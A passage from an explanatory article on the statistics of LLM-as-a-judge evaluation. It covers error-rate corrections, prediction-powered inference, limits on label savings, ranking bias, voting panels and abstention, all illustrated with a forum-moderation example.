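The raw share can also be too low. If 80% of comments were insults, the same judge would flag only 74%. The correction can give impossible answers. If the judge flagged 8% of comments, the formula would put the share of insults at −2.5%, which would mean the sample was unusual by chance or the assumed error rates are wrong.

Estimating the error rates from comments that people have labelled adds uncertainty. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In their simulations, the usual interval around the raw share almost never contained the true value, while theirs did about 95% of the time. The forum can easily run the judge on more comments, but this reduces only the uncertainty about the flagged share. The uncertainty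 about the error rates remains, and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 magnifies it. That divisor is 0.8 for the judge in the example, but would be only 0.2 for a judge with Se and Sp both at 0.6.

Suppose the moderators label 200 random comments, of which about 25 are insults, and the judge has read so many others that the forum knows the flagged share almost exactly. The formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a margin of error of about 5.2 percentage points around the 12.5%. If the moderators instead just counted the insults among their 200 comments, the margin would be 4.6 points. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, and not as direct evidence of how common insults are.

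With both rates at 0.9, the corrected judge beats simple counting only if between 17% and 83% of comments are insults. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough to beat counting. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected estimate is zero, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Other estimates will usually need more labels.

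### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

A better method uses the labels for both purposes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a model's predictions for a large sample and correct them with a small labelled one. For the forum, the estimate is:

π = h + λ(f − f_L)

Here h is the share of insults among the labelled comments, f_L is the share of those comments that the judge flags, and f is the share it flags among all the others. The weight λ is 1 in the original method. Suppose 14% of the labelled comments are insults, and the judge flags 21.5% of the labelled comments and 20% of the rest. The labelled sample probably contains a slightly higher share of insults than the rest, so the original method lowers the estimate from 14% to 12.5%.

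This works whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the labelled comments are a random sample of the comments the forum wants to know about. But if the judge is poor, its verdicts can add more noise than they remove. *PPI++* (2023) therefore chooses λ from the data, and a useless judge gets a weight near zero. These are the margins of error for the same 200 labels:

| Method | Margin of error |
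|---|---|
| Count the insults among the labels | ±4.6 points |
| Correct the flagged share with Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.55) | ±3.4 points |

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies the method to simulated survey answers. A city could ask a few hundred drivers how they would react to constant sirens, simulate thousands more, and use the gap between real and simulated answers to correct the simulated average. The corrected average would still be wrong about drivers' behavior if they don't react the way they say they would.

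With very few labels, any correction becomes unstable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits the judge's estimated error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. This adds a small bias but reduces the random error. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

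Rogan and Gladen's formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labels are old. Suppose the share of insults has risen from 12.5% to 30% since the moderators labelled their sample, but the judge's error rates are still 10%. The judge now flags 34% of comments, and the formula correctly gives 30%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would subtract the old gap of 7.5 points and give 26.5%.

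But if members switch to sarcastic insults and the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.6, it will flag only 25% of comments and the formula will give 19%. Error rates measured beforehand may also stop being accurate once developers train a model to score well with the judge. Labeling a fresh random sample protects against both problems, but no correction can fix labels that are in dispute.

### How many labels a judge can save

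In the example, the best version of prediction-powered inference makes 200 labels as informative as 356. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that there is a limit to such gains. They consider a developer who wants to know how often a new model answers correctly and uses another model as the judge. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the labels can become at most this many times as informative, however many verdicts the judge gives:

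1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the new model. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, because a good model makes few mistakes and a judge that errs at least as often can't pick them out reliably.

The limit applies to unbiased methods that use a random sample of labels. It doesn't apply when the judge is much better than the model it grades, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A judge with half the model's error rate could make the labels up to four times as informative. In experiments on two benchmarks, the labels became more than twice as informative only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and the gain was often well below a factor of two.

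For many of the action plans that Kim and colleagues want to test, the judge would probably make mistakes more often than the plans fail. This would happen, for example, if 95% of plans passed a test and the judge assessed 90% of them correctly. If 90% of plans passed and the judge assessed 90% correctly, using it would save only about a quarter of the labels needed to estimate how many plans fail.

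### Ranking systems

A bias that affects every group equally leaves their ranking unchanged even if it distorts the estimates, but a judge's bias often varies between groups. Suppose 10% of comments are insults on both a forum's diet board and its politics board, and the judge flags 90% of the insults on each. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments about diets and 15% of those about politics, which are more heated. It will then flag 13.5% of all comments on the diet board and 22.5% on the politics board, although insults are equally common on both.

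Correcting both figures with the judge's average error rates widens the false gap between them from 9 points to 11. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, the corrected figures are 4.4% for diets and 15.6% for politics.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ranged from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference correctly showed Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three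 times its true lead.

In biology, the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, which was a warning sign. In mathematics, the judge's measured error rates looked acceptable and did not differ significantly between the models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner where the true gap was 0.3 points. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system, but does not treat good rates as a guarantee that the corrected comparison is right.

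A judge can even reverse a ranking. This happens if the judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and every model being ranked is right wherever the judge is right. Any further question a model gets right is one the judge got wrong, so the judge marks the correct answer as a mistake, and the most accurate model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of questions in a general knowledge test, ranked the ten leading models badly out of order.

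More verdicts from the same judge can't correct its bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone don't reveal whether a judge favors longer answers because of their length or because they are better. Distinguishing the two requires some trusted labels, or a test that presents the same answer in different forms.

Prediction-powered inference can also help here when there are human labels for both systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies it to translation systems. For each text, the paper takes the difference between the two systems' scores, once using human ratings and once using an automatic judge's. The judge reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly the squared correlation between these two sets of differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the labels.

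### When a plan must pass three tests

Estimates and rankings can still be accurate when a judge makes many mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out or can be subtracted. But when a judge decides whether a single plan may go ahead, its mistakes add up, since one wrong verdict is enough to reject a sound plan.

Suppose a judge applies the generalization, utility and autonomy tests with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and its errors on the three tests are independent. Call a plan sound if it really passes all three, and suppose 5% of plans fail exactly one. The probability that the judge approves a sound plan is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so it rejects about 27% of sound plans. The judge approves a plan that fails one test only if it misses that failure and correctly passes the plan on the other two tests, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%.

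For 1,000 plans, the expected results are:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 693 | 257 | 950 |
| Unsound | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 697 | 303 | 1,000 |

Only about 15% of the rejected plans are unsound, so a rejection is weak evidence against a plan. An approval is more informative, because it lowers the probability that a plan fails a test from 5% to 0.6%. The judge would need a specificity of about 98.4% on each test for half of its rejections to be right.

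The errors may not be independent. If one misreading of a plan caused false alarms on all three tests, the judge would reject as few as 10% of sound plans. But the tests depend on one another, so a mistake on one could change the result of another.

### Why a panel helps less than expected

One remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority answer. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than a single judge.

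Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, but identifying that judge requires labels. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

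The choice of items may have made the panel look worse. Kohli deliberately took a third of them from those that most divided people, and if the models side together with a large human minority, the study counts this as a shared error. But the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair counts as correct, so disputed labels probably don't fully explain the result.

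Majority voting is especially weak when the judges share a bias. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Human experts had labelled about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges had to notice the same mistake.

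The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges label it invalid. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its estimates of the share of each model's feedback that was valid were off by at most 2.8 percentage points. A majority vote's estimates were off by up to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts.

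The veto gives good estimates largely because its mistakes cancel out. At the rates above, the invalid feedback it misses makes up 5.2% of all feedback, and the valid feedback it wrongly rejects makes up 4.2%. It therefore flags about 6.5% of feedback, close to the true 7.5%, but only about a third of what it flags is invalid. It would be a reasonable way to measure the quality of feedback but a bad way to decide which comments a student sees. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's summary, sensibly advises treating vetoed feedback as suspect, which need not mean deleting it.

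More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges, so a voting rule could have caught that portion only by rejecting feedback that every judge accepted. If each judge had independently caught a fifth of the invalid feedback, all 14 would have missed only about 4% of it. The threshold of four votes came from human labels, and a panel with different voting patterns might need a different threshold.

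Jain and colleagues got their best estimates by measuring each judge's error rates on labelled feedback and correcting for them, which cut the largest error to 1.2 points. This method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades, which did not hold in Fiedler's biology test.

Small panels can still reduce bias. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found an improvement with two judges and little further benefit beyond three. Panels did better when their members differed in other settings as well as the model. On the forum, three varied judges would probably be a better use of money than nine similar ones.

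### Abstaining and passing cases to people

A judge doesn't have to decide every case. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) proposes a system for checking factual answers in which the judge gives a verdict at once if it is confident enough. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again. If it is still unsure, it abstains and leaves the case for a person.

The operator sets the highest acceptable error rate for the verdicts the judge gives, and the system uses labelled cases to determine how confident the judge must be to give one. A low error rate on those cases may be luck, so the system calculates an upper limit that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. If five of the judge's 100 verdicts on those cases are wrong, the limit at 95% confidence is about 10%. Even with no mistakes, the judge would need to give at least 59 verdicts to bring the limit below 5%.

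This guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones and that the labels are right. Strictly, it also covers only confidence thresholds chosen in advance, whereas the standard version of the system searches for the pair of thresholds that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues offer a more cautious version that accounts for this search.

Even a valid guarantee limits only the average error rate across all accepted verdicts. The silent judge is wrong about only 5% of the forum's comments, so it would meet a 6% limit even though it misses every insult. A forum should therefore set a separate limit on missed insults.

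Abstaining also works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a commercial judge that settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger model. On prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge in the study was confident but did little better than chance. Sending a stronger model only the cases where judges disagree has the same weakness, because it would have missed the invalid feedback that all 14 judges in Singapore accepted. People therefore need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well.

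Abstention can distort estimates and rankings too. If the judge passes most borderline comments to moderators, the comments it keeps are no longer typical of the forum, so the forum has to include the moderators' decisions when it estimates the share of insults. Dorner and colleagues point out that abstention can also bias a comparison of systems when the judge abstains more often for some than for others.

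For the three ethical tests, the forum's simplest option would be to have people review every rejection. They would read 303 plans instead of 1,000 and, if they made no mistakes, approve the 257 sound ones among them. The four unsound plans that the judge approved would be much harder to find. A random check of 100 approved plans would have less than an even chance of including any of them.
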